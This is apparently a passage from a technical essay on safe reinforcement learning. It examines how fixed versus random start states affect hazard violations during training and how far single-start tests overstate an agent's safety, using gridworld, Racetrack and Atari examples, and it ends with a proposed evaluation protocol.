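Early on, random starts cause more violations per move than corner starts. They cause fewer per episode because some episodes begin close to the goal. The untrained agent also commits fewer violations before it first reaches the goal. With a short time limit, however, many corner episodes would end before the agent got near a hazard.

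Late in training, it is clearer that random starts cause more violations. On the starred route, the agent can enter a hazard only after at least two random moves. Under random starts, many of the best routes begin or pass beside a hazard, where one random move is enough. If training continues long after the agent has learned the task, random starts will therefore also cause more violations in total.

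### Safe cells that are not recoverable

A safe cell is one that is not a hazard. A safe cell is recoverable if some policy starting there can avoid every hazard. In the original grid, all 21 safe cells are recoverable, because every move goes where the agent chooses.

Now suppose the floor is slippery, and each move has a 5% chance of going to the left of the intended direction and a 5% chance of going to the right. Cell (2,3) has hazards above it and to its right. If the agent moves left, it may slip up into (2,4), and if it moves down, it may slip sideways into (3,3). The other two moves are directly towards a hazard. The cell is safe, but the agent cannot leave it without at least a 5% chance of a violation, whatever its policy.

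The definition treats this 5% risk the same as certain disaster. In a random environment, a designer may prefer to call a cell recoverable if the best policy keeps the risk below a small limit.

With momentum, a start can be doomed outright, like that of the braking car in the previous section. In Racetrack, a grid game that researchers use as a simple model of driving, a car can change its speed by at most one cell per step in each dimension, and then moves at the new speed. To stop from speed v, it needs

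(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

free cells ahead. Suppose the car is in a straight corridor that ends in a wall, its brakes never fail, and the reset draws one of ten positions, with 0 to 9 free cells ahead, and a speed from 0 to 5.

| Starting speed | Free cells needed to stop | Doomed positions out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

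Of the 60 possible starts, 20 lead to a crash whatever the agent does, even though none of them is inside a wall. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem on a full Racetrack map, and leaves out tests that combine the normal start line with a random speed because most of those starts were unsolvable.

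### How doomed starts distort costs and constraints

With uniform starts in the corridor, even a perfect driver crashes in 33% of episodes. An agent that also crashes from 10% of the recoverable starts has a crash rate of 40%, compared with 36.7% for one that crashes from 5% of them. The first agent causes twice as many avoidable crashes, but its overall rate is only 3.3 percentage points higher.

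As in the previous section, too many doomed starts make a constraint impossible to satisfy. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain's *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires a whole episode to stay safe with probability at least 1 − δ, so the share of doomed starts can't exceed δ. In the corridor, a third of the starts are doomed, so no agent can satisfy the constraint if δ is below one third.

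A learning algorithm may not show that the constraint is infeasible. Many methods raise the penalty on cost while the agent is over its limit. Here the penalty would keep rising until the reward hardly mattered, and the agent might not drive even from good starts, because of crashes it can't prevent from other starts.

### Filtering starts by working backwards

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, a short computation finds the recoverable cells:

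1. Mark every hazard.
2. Mark every move that has any chance of leading to a marked cell.
3. Mark every cell whose moves are all marked, and return to step 2 until nothing changes.

In the slippery grid, the first pass marks 22 of the 84 moves, including all four in (2,3). Marking that cell adds three moves in (1,3) and three in (2,2), for a total of 28. Every other cell keeps at least one unmarked move, so the computation stops there. This leaves 20 recoverable cells that the reset can draw from.

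The strict rule causes odd behaviour, though. In (2,5), the only unmarked move is up, into the outer wall. An agent that accepts no risk has to keep pushing against the wall until it slips sideways, which happens on one move in ten.

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, do the same computation from experience, without known probabilities. Their barrier-learner keeps a table B, in which every entry starts at zero. After each move, it makes the update

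B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max B(s′, a′),

where d is 1 if the move caused damage and 0 otherwise, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Since log(0) is minus infinity, a single damaging move sets its entry to minus infinity for good. The same happens to a move that leads to a state whose entries are all minus infinity.

The barrier-learner works alongside an ordinary method such as Q-learning and rules out the marked actions. On the original grid, where moves never slip, each of the eight fatal moves could then cause at most one violation, so the agent would enter a hazard at most eight times during training, wherever it started. With random starts, it would probably find all eight fatal moves sooner. An agent that always starts in the corner might settle on its route after fewer violations but know less about the board.

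A table of this kind isn't practical for a video game. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) instead uses a trained agent to filter start states for the Atari game Breakout. The researchers generated 1,000 starts by playing random actions, ranked them by the agent's value estimates, and drew 100 at random from the best 250. They acknowledge that this favours starts from which such an agent does well. That bias is a serious problem for safety training, because the filter may discard difficult but recoverable starts along with hopeless ones.

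### The closest controlled comparison

In *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (2022), Gros, Hermanns and colleagues trained DQN agents on Racetrack maps where each attempt to change speed failed 20% of the time. They compared training from the start line with training from any free cell, always with the car at rest. The start line has several cells, so it provides a narrow start distribution rather than a single fixed start.

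On a ring-shaped map, the agent with random starts reached the goal soon after training began. The agent that always began at the start line needed about 17,000 episodes to reach it for the first time. The researchers then ran the finished policies from every cell and estimated the probability of reaching the goal without a crash. The start-line agent happened to find the bottom route first, and it never learned to drive in the top part of the ring.

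This supports the argument from the grid, but it doesn't isolate knowledge of hazards, because a car can fail to reach the goal without crashing, for example by never moving. Gros and colleagues also chose the ring because the effect was most striking there.

Random starts did not make the agents safe everywhere either. On two of the three maps, the best agents trained from random cells still crashed more than half the time from large parts of the track. Some of these crashes may have been unavoidable, since even the best possible driver will sometimes crash on a slippery road. Gros and colleagues suggest starting more training episodes in the regions where a policy does worst.

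The 2020 Racetrack study helps explain how an agent can crash rarely without knowing what to do near a wall. Gros and colleagues compared DQN agents with agents that had learned to imitate optimal driving, and counted fatal actions, after which a crash is unavoidable. The DQN agents chose fatal actions more often than the ordinary imitators, yet they crashed less. The researchers attribute this to the DQN agents staying out of situations where a fatal mistake is possible. They report only the best version of each kind of agent, so we can't tell whether fixed or random starts contributed to the result.

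No published experiment appears to have trained otherwise identical agents from fixed and random starts and counted their violations during training. The claim that random starts teach an agent more about hazards but lead to more violations late in training is therefore an inference from the grid and from how the learning rules work. Counting the violations would be easy in a simulator. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, plots cumulative wall crashes over 2.5 million training steps on 15 racetracks, but it compares learning methods, not start distributions.

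### When early penalties make an agent too cautious

More contact with hazards does not always teach an agent where they are. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) shows this in Island Navigation, a grid world in which the agent has to reach a goal without entering the water, which brings a penalty and ends the episode. The only reward is at the goal, and episodes last at most 100 steps.

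One DQN agent trained on an image of the grid, and another trained on the same image plus its distance to the nearest water cell. The agent without the distance explored at first, then moved back and forth between two or three cells near its start. This kept it out of the water, but it didn't reach the goal consistently. It estimated low values for every cell, whether or not water was nearby. The agent with the distance learned low values beside the water and high values farther away, explored more of the island and found the best route.

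Mani and colleagues attribute the difference to the lasting influence of early penalties. Each episode used one of four versions of the island, with different starts, goals and water, because an agent with a single version could memorise a sequence of moves. The experiment therefore did not test a fixed start. Whether random starts within each island would have helped remains untested. Random starts would have brought early penalties from more places, but also earlier rewards, since some episodes would have begun near the goal.

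In practice, nobody gives the agent the distance to every hazard, so Mani and colleagues train a second network to estimate it. After each episode, they label every state the agent visited with the number of steps left before an unsafe event. If none occurred, the label is the longest distance the network considers. The network learns to predict the probability of each distance, and the agent receives these probabilities as an extra input.

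They added the network to CPO, a standard method for constrained problems, and averaged the results over five runs. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, the number of drops during training fell from 6,667 to 4,797, and the final return rose from 4,154 to 7,176. In a driving task, total cost fell from 2,715 to 1,997, and the success rate rose from about 9% to 47%. A better estimate of danger can therefore reduce violations without making the agent worse at its task.

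The network worked better when it learned from the agent's varied past experience than when it learned only from the current policy. An agent that has settled on one route provides little new information about the surrounding cells, so random starts might also improve the network's estimates, though the paper does not test this.

Counting steps to an unsafe event can also make a doomed start state look safe. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. An agent at the beginning of the track cannot avoid that state, but it is many steps away from it. The backward computation would mark the entire track as doomed.

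### When the training itself can do harm

On real equipment, the agent has to be safe while it learns as well as afterwards. Random starts can be dangerous there because someone would have to place the robot beside each hazard, and its first random move might send it straight in.

Training in simulation avoids this if the simulator is accurate enough. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* trained its agents entirely in simulation, including all their crashes, and then transferred them to a real car without further training. But if a simulator models tyre grip incorrectly, it will also misrepresent which starts are recoverable.

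If the agent must learn on the equipment itself, resets can move it away from danger. In Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues' *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020), an automatic teacher monitors the learner and intervenes before a violation. The teacher has a set of reset controllers that can each return the learner to safety. It doesn't need to know how to do the task well or how the environment works. It learns from the learner's progress which controller to use in each situation to produce the best final policy.

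*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) describes a teacher that takes over when the learner enters a trigger state, with a separate set of trigger states for each kind of intervention. In the original grid, the triggers could be the seven cells beside the hazards. A teacher that always sent the learner back from these cells would prevent every violation, and the learner could still practise the starred route. But a learner that started in the top left cell would be trapped, because both neighbouring cells, (2,5) and (1,4), are triggers. The learner would also get no practice beside the hazards. A later stage could let it enter the trigger cells and block only the eight fatal moves, so that it learned to pass the hazards safely.

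According to the 2022 paper, Turchetta and colleagues train the teacher beforehand, and each learner serves as one episode of the teacher's training. With a single expensive robot, most of those learners would have to be simulated.

Another approach is to widen the start distribution in stages. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) first draw start states uniformly from a set they assume is safe, and note that a designer can remove any that turn out to be unsafe. They then run the trained policy many times to estimate two regions, one where it meets a strict limit on violations and a larger one where it meets only a looser limit. A second round of training starts from states in the larger region but outside the smaller one.

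They report that this gave tighter guarantees than adding random disturbances or random actions. They ran their experiments in simulation, where a failed attempt does no damage. On a physical machine, the second round would deliberately start the agent where its safety is least certain, so a person or a backup controller would still need to be ready to stop it.

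## Do tests from a single start overstate safety and generalisation?

A test from a single start shows how an agent behaves from that start. It overstates the agent's safety or generality if people read the result as covering the whole environment. Running more episodes from the same start doesn't solve this problem, and in a deterministic environment it adds no information.

### A hundred copies of one episode

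Suppose an agent that trained from the corner of the 21-cell grid has learned the policy below. Each arrow shows the move it makes from that cell.

```
row 5    v   >   >   >   G
row 4    >   H   H   >   ^
row 3    >   >   H   >   ^
row 2    >   >   >   >   ^
row 1    >   >   >   >   ^
col      1   2   3   4   5
```

Starting from the corner, the agent follows the starred route from the first section and reaches the goal in eight moves. But the arrows in (1,4) and (2,3) point into a hazard, and the arrows in (1,5) and (1,3) lead to those two cells. The agent therefore commits a violation when it starts from any of these 4 of the 21 safe cells.

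An evaluator who runs 100 episodes from the corner will record 100 successes and no violations. Nothing in these episodes is random, so all 100 repeat the same eight moves and amount to one observation. A confidence interval that treats them as independent is meaningless. If the evaluator instead draws each start uniformly from the safe cells, the agent enters a hazard in 19% of episodes on average (4/21), and its success rate falls to 81%.

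Randomness makes episodes from the corner differ from one another, but they still only show what happens when the agent starts there. In the previous section, a trained agent that moved at random 10% of the time entered a hazard in about 0.3% of corner episodes and in 2% to 3% of episodes with random starts. Running ten thousand corner episodes would give a precise estimate of the corner rate, but the rate for random starts would still be unknown.

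### What the corner result implies for other starts

If two start distributions are similar, an agent's scores under them must be similar too. A common measure of similarity is the total variation distance, which Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, use to compare successive policies. For two start distributions it is

TV(ρ, μ) = ½ Σ |ρ(s) − μ(s)|.

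This is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. An agent's score is the average of V^π(s) over its starts, so its two scores differ by Σ (ρ(s) − μ(s)) V^π(s). The gap is widest when all the probability that moves goes from the state with the lowest value to the state with the highest. Therefore

|J_ρ(π) − J_μ(π)| ≤ (V_max − V_min) × TV(ρ, μ).

In the grid, μ gives the corner a probability of 1, while ρ gives every safe cell 1/21. The distance between them is ½ × (20/21 + 20 × 1/21) = 20/21, or about 0.95. Violation rates lie between 0 and 1, so a rate of 0% from the corner guarantees only that the rate under uniform starts is at most about 95%. The bound rules out no possible return. With γ = 0.9, values in the grid lie between 0 and 0.9, and all of these are within 0.86 of the corner's 0.43, as the bound requires of the return under uniform starts.

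The cells that the agent passes through give a tighter limit. The policy depends only on the current cell, so an episode that starts in (2,1) is the same as the rest of the corner episode from that cell. The corner test therefore shows that all eight starred cells are safe starts. The other 13 could all lead to a hazard, so the upper limit is 13/21, or 62%, which is more than three times the true rate.

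The bound is more useful when few deployment episodes begin away from the tested start. If at most 5% do, the agent's violation rate can be at most 5 percentage points higher than in the test. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) uses the same distance to bound the error that an inaccurate model of the environment can cause in an agent's predicted costs.

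### Memorised games on Atari

Researchers who tested agents on Atari games faced the same problem. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) lets programs play dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that almost all of these games are deterministic. The agent always starts in the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same outcome.

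Atari 2600 games commonly generated random numbers from a fixed seed but advanced the generator on every frame, including those of the title screen, according to *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015). Human players would seldom have noticed the fixed seed, because their delay before starting to play made each game different. A program that starts at the same moment every time gets the same game.

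Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, an algorithm built to show how far an agent can exploit this. The Brute stores the sequences of actions it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally takes a random action in search of a better one. Under an earlier test protocol, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

They then introduced sticky actions, where the environment has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. The table gives average scores for the Brute and DQN after 50 million frames of training, with and without sticky actions.

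| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute, which replays a memorised list of moves, scored about twice as much as DQN, which responds to what is on the screen. With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, whereas DQN never lost more than 11%.

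### What each remedy varies

Before sticky actions were introduced, evaluators mostly tried to solve the problem by varying the start. The simplest way is to have the agent do nothing for a random number of frames before it takes control. These no-ops work only if something in the game changes while the agent waits. Machado and colleagues give Freeway as a game where no-ops have no effect, and they would have none in the 21-cell grid either.

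Hausknecht and Stone tried random waits of 0 to 499 frames on an agent that had memorised its moves. Its score changed in 60 of 61 games, and in the other, Pitfall, it was zero with or without the waits. But the waits also badly hurt a second agent, which had trained with occasional random actions and was supposed to be more robust. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that this form of randomness might be too harsh. Randomly repeating actions disrupted the memorising agent's play but had very little effect on the second agent. They ran each agent through the 61 games only once per setting, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

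Human starts move the agent much further. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) introduced 100 starting points per game, sampled from a professional's play, to test agents in states they might not have trained on. The table shows some of DQN's results on a scale where 0 is a random agent's score and 100 is a human professional's.

| Game | No-op starts | Human starts |
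|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 70 | −1 |
| Alien | 43 | 7 |
| Seaquest | 26 | 6 |
| Freeway | 102 | 101 |
| Breakout | 1,327 | 1,149 |
| Assault | 246 | 685 |

DQN's score on this scale was lower from human starts in at least 42 of the 49 games, and in six games it did worse than random play. The start may not explain the whole gap, because games with human starts could last 30 minutes, while games with no-op starts lasted at most five. A late start can also make a good score impossible. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent can score 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not if it takes over near the end.

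The choice of start also affected how agents compared. A version of DQN that trained with 100 copies playing in parallel beat the ordinary version in 31 games from no-op starts and in 41 from human starts. The researchers suggest that the parallel version may have generalised better because it trained on far more states.

Neither no-ops nor human starts rule out memorisation. Once the first state is set, the rest of the game is still deterministic, so an agent that can tell 100 starts apart could memorise 100 sequences. Machado and his co-authors note that methods like the Brute still perform well under both, so they recommend sticky actions as the standard.

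Sticky actions have the opposite weakness in the grid. Suppose an agent has memorised four moves right and four moves up, and its first move always works. With sticky actions, there is a 25% chance that its first move up becomes another move right, into the wall, and it then runs out of moves before it reaches the goal. An agent that observes its position would move up again. The test therefore exposes the memorised sequence, but the policy with the arrows passes with no violations. That policy's route has only one turn, where the wall keeps it on the route, so it never comes near its four bad cells.

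| Test | First state | Later moves | Violations by the policy with the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed start | the corner | deterministic | 0% |
| Random no-ops | the corner, since nothing moves | deterministic | 0% |
| Sticky actions | the corner | random | 0% |
| Starts from another player's games | cells that player visited | deterministic | depends on that player's routes |
| Uniform random start | any safe cell | deterministic | 19% |

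Scores from different kinds of test are hard to compare. When Uber announced Go-Explore's record on Montezuma's Revenge, Irpan (2018) objected in a blog post that the reported scores came from tests with random initial actions only, while the tests behind the best earlier results had also used sticky actions. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be due to an easier test.

### Where published safety tasks start

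Safety researchers often test new methods on grids, with starts that range from a single corner to every cell. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a grid with obstacles that the agent may cross up to five times per episode. Satija and colleagues use a smaller grid with pits, which the agent may enter up to twice. Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023), in *C-MCTS*, introduce Safe Gridworld, which has wind and does not allow the agent to enter any unsafe square. Ma, Bastani and colleagues test a method called CAP on randomly generated grids. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, provide a larger suite of tasks for simulated robots.

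| Task | Size | First state | What else varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle grid | 25 × 25 | always (24,24) | position of the goal on the far side; 5% of moves go astray |
| Pit grid | 12 × 12 | always (12,12) | positions of the pits and goal; 5% of moves are random |
| Safe Gridworld | 8 × 8 | one of several cells in the bottom left | wind pushes the agent down 30% of the time in eight squares |
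| CAP grid | 8 × 8 | every state equally likely | rewards and costs; 20% chance of slipping |
| Safety-Gymnasium, Run task | continuous | random direction, set speed | robot and type of hazard, as the user chooses |

Episodes in the first two grids vary because the goal, the pits and some of the moves are random. But the agent always begins in a safe region on the opposite side from the goal. These tests therefore provide little evidence about how an agent would behave if it began beside an obstacle, except when its route takes it beside one.

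The claims of the two papers are limited in the same way. Both define the cost budget from a single start state, for simplicity, and note that their results extend to random starts. Satija and colleagues prove that, during learning, if one policy meets the budget from the start state, the next one will too, provided the policy changes slowly enough. A good score on either grid is not evidence that the agent is safe wherever it starts.

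Safe Gridworld has several starts, but they are all in the bottom left, and the wind blows in the squares at the top. Parthasarathy and colleagues report zero constraint violations in this environment, although the agent plans with a model that leaves out the wind. The result would be more informative if some test episodes began in the wind, where the model is wrong.

The CAP grid has the widest range of starts. Across 100 random grids, the method never produced a policy that exceeded the cost limit in any of its 30 training rounds. Without its safety penalty, it produced about ten per grid, so the test can distinguish a cautious method from a careless one. However, a policy counts as exceeding the limit only if its average cost over all 64 starts is above 0.1. The final policies had an average cost of 0.098, so some starts could be well above the limit if others were below it.

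In Safety-Gymnasium, a fixed start would matter less in the Goal task than in the Run task. In Goal, a new goal appears in a random place each time the robot reaches the previous one, so a single long episode can take the robot through much of the map. In Run, the robot only has to cross to the other side.

### When a single start is the right test

If deployment always begins in the corner and the grid never changes, the corner test measures the right quantity, and the policy with the arrows will never enter a hazard in use. Rejecting it for its 19% violation rate under uniform starts would penalise it for situations that never arise.

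A uniform test can even fail to distinguish between policies that behave very differently from the corner. Suppose a second policy moves up twice from the corner and then right twice, into the hazard at (3,3), but reaches the goal from every cell off that path. It also has four bad starts: (1,1), (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3). Both policies therefore have a violation rate of 19% under uniform starts, although from the corner the first never enters a hazard and the second always does.

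The argument for a single start holds only if nothing moves the agent off its route. A slippery floor can move it, and so can a person who picks up a robot and puts it down elsewhere, or another controller that hands over mid-task. If the evaluator expects such disturbances, it is better to keep the deployment start and add them to the test at a realistic rate than to draw starts uniformly, because each state then counts in proportion to how often the agent will face it.

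Testing from a fixed start is also enough only for claims about that start. An agent that has learned one route through a maze has not necessarily learned the rest of the maze. As an earlier section described, agents lost from a few per cent to almost all of their score when only their start changed.

### How random starts can mislead

Random starts can make a test too easy, because many of them are close to the goal. In the grid, 11 of the 21 safe cells are within four moves of the goal. An agent that can find the goal only from those cells succeeds in 52% of episodes with uniform starts, but never from the corner.

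An average over start states can also hide a dangerous one, especially in a large environment. In a grid with 400 safe cells, a single cell from which the agent always enters a hazard adds only 0.25 percentage points to the violation rate when starts are uniformly random. A test of 100 such episodes has a 78% chance of never starting there. If deployment often begins in that cell, the test greatly underestimates the violation rate.

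Another problem arises when the test starts are the same as the training starts. An agent trained from all 21 cells could have memorised a good move for each. A uniform test then measures how well it learned those cells, which may be all its user needs, but provides no evidence about new situations. Changing the random seed does not help, since it only draws the same cells in a different order.

Holding out some starts only partly solves the problem. If the reset never places the agent in five of the cells during training, they count as held-out starts, but the agent may have passed through them hundreds of times. For the policy with the arrows, all 20 cells other than the corner are held out, but 7 of them lie on its training route. Its violation rate is 20% (4/20) over all the held-out cells but 31% (4/13) over those off the route. Evaluators should therefore check the training records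 for held-out starts that the agent visited, and report results from those starts separately.

### A test protocol

A few changes to the usual test would avoid most of these problems:

1. Before training, write down where the agent is expected to start in use, and set aside some starts for testing only.
2. Test from the deployment starts, and make this the main result. Include the disturbances that the agent will face.
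3. Test from the held-out starts and report the result separately. If the agent is meant to handle new layouts, hold out whole layouts as well.
4. Report the violation rate for each start and identify the worst one. List any start from which no policy could avoid a violation separately, so that it doesn't count against the agent.
5. If there are few enough starts, test all of them. Otherwise, draw them independently and report an upper limit on the violation rate as well as the rate itself.

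For the policy with the arrows, the report could be as short as this:

| Starts | Number that lead to a hazard | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment start (the corner) | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Held out, but on the training route | 0 of 7 | 0% |
| Held out and off the route | 4 of 13 | 31% |
| Worst starts: (1,3), (1,4), (1,5), (2,3) | 4 of 4 | 100% |

With the results for each start, readers can also calculate the violation rate for their own use of the agent by weighting each start by how often they expect it. For example, if the agent will start in the corner 90% of the time and in a uniformly random cell otherwise, the expected rate is 1.9%.

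Because the grid is deterministic, one episode from each cell gives the exact answer, so testing every start takes only 21 episodes. An evaluator who drew cells at random would need about 77 on average to cover them all. Seven well-chosen episodes are enough for the policy with the arrows, because each one also tests the cells it passes through.

When moves are random or the starts are too numerous to list, a test with no violations does not prove that the true rate is zero. If the agent violates a constraint with probability p per episode, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

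(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 100 independent episodes without a violation, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 episodes without a violation, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one violation occurs in n episodes, the limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The limit applies only to the start distribution the evaluator sampled. A hundred episodes from the corner can limit the violation rate from the corner, but not the rate under uniform starts. Even a limit for uniform starts is weak evidence about any one cell. Each cell contributes only 1/21 of the average, so the average can be 1% when the rate from the worst cell is 21%.

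To show with 95% confidence that no cell has a violation rate above 1%, the evaluator can run 299 episodes from each cell, or 6,279 in total, and check that none contains a violation. A cell with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing 299 episodes without a violation.

The test must also use new episodes. If an evaluator tests many saved versions of an agent and keeps the one with the fewest violations, its low count may be due to luck. Machado and colleagues warn that the best score during training is therefore a biased estimate, and that the chosen version needs a second, independent evaluation.

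Finally, the limit applies to one trained agent. A claim about a training method requires testing several agents trained separately, because their safety can vary widely, as it did in the takeover tests on the simulated Humanoid.
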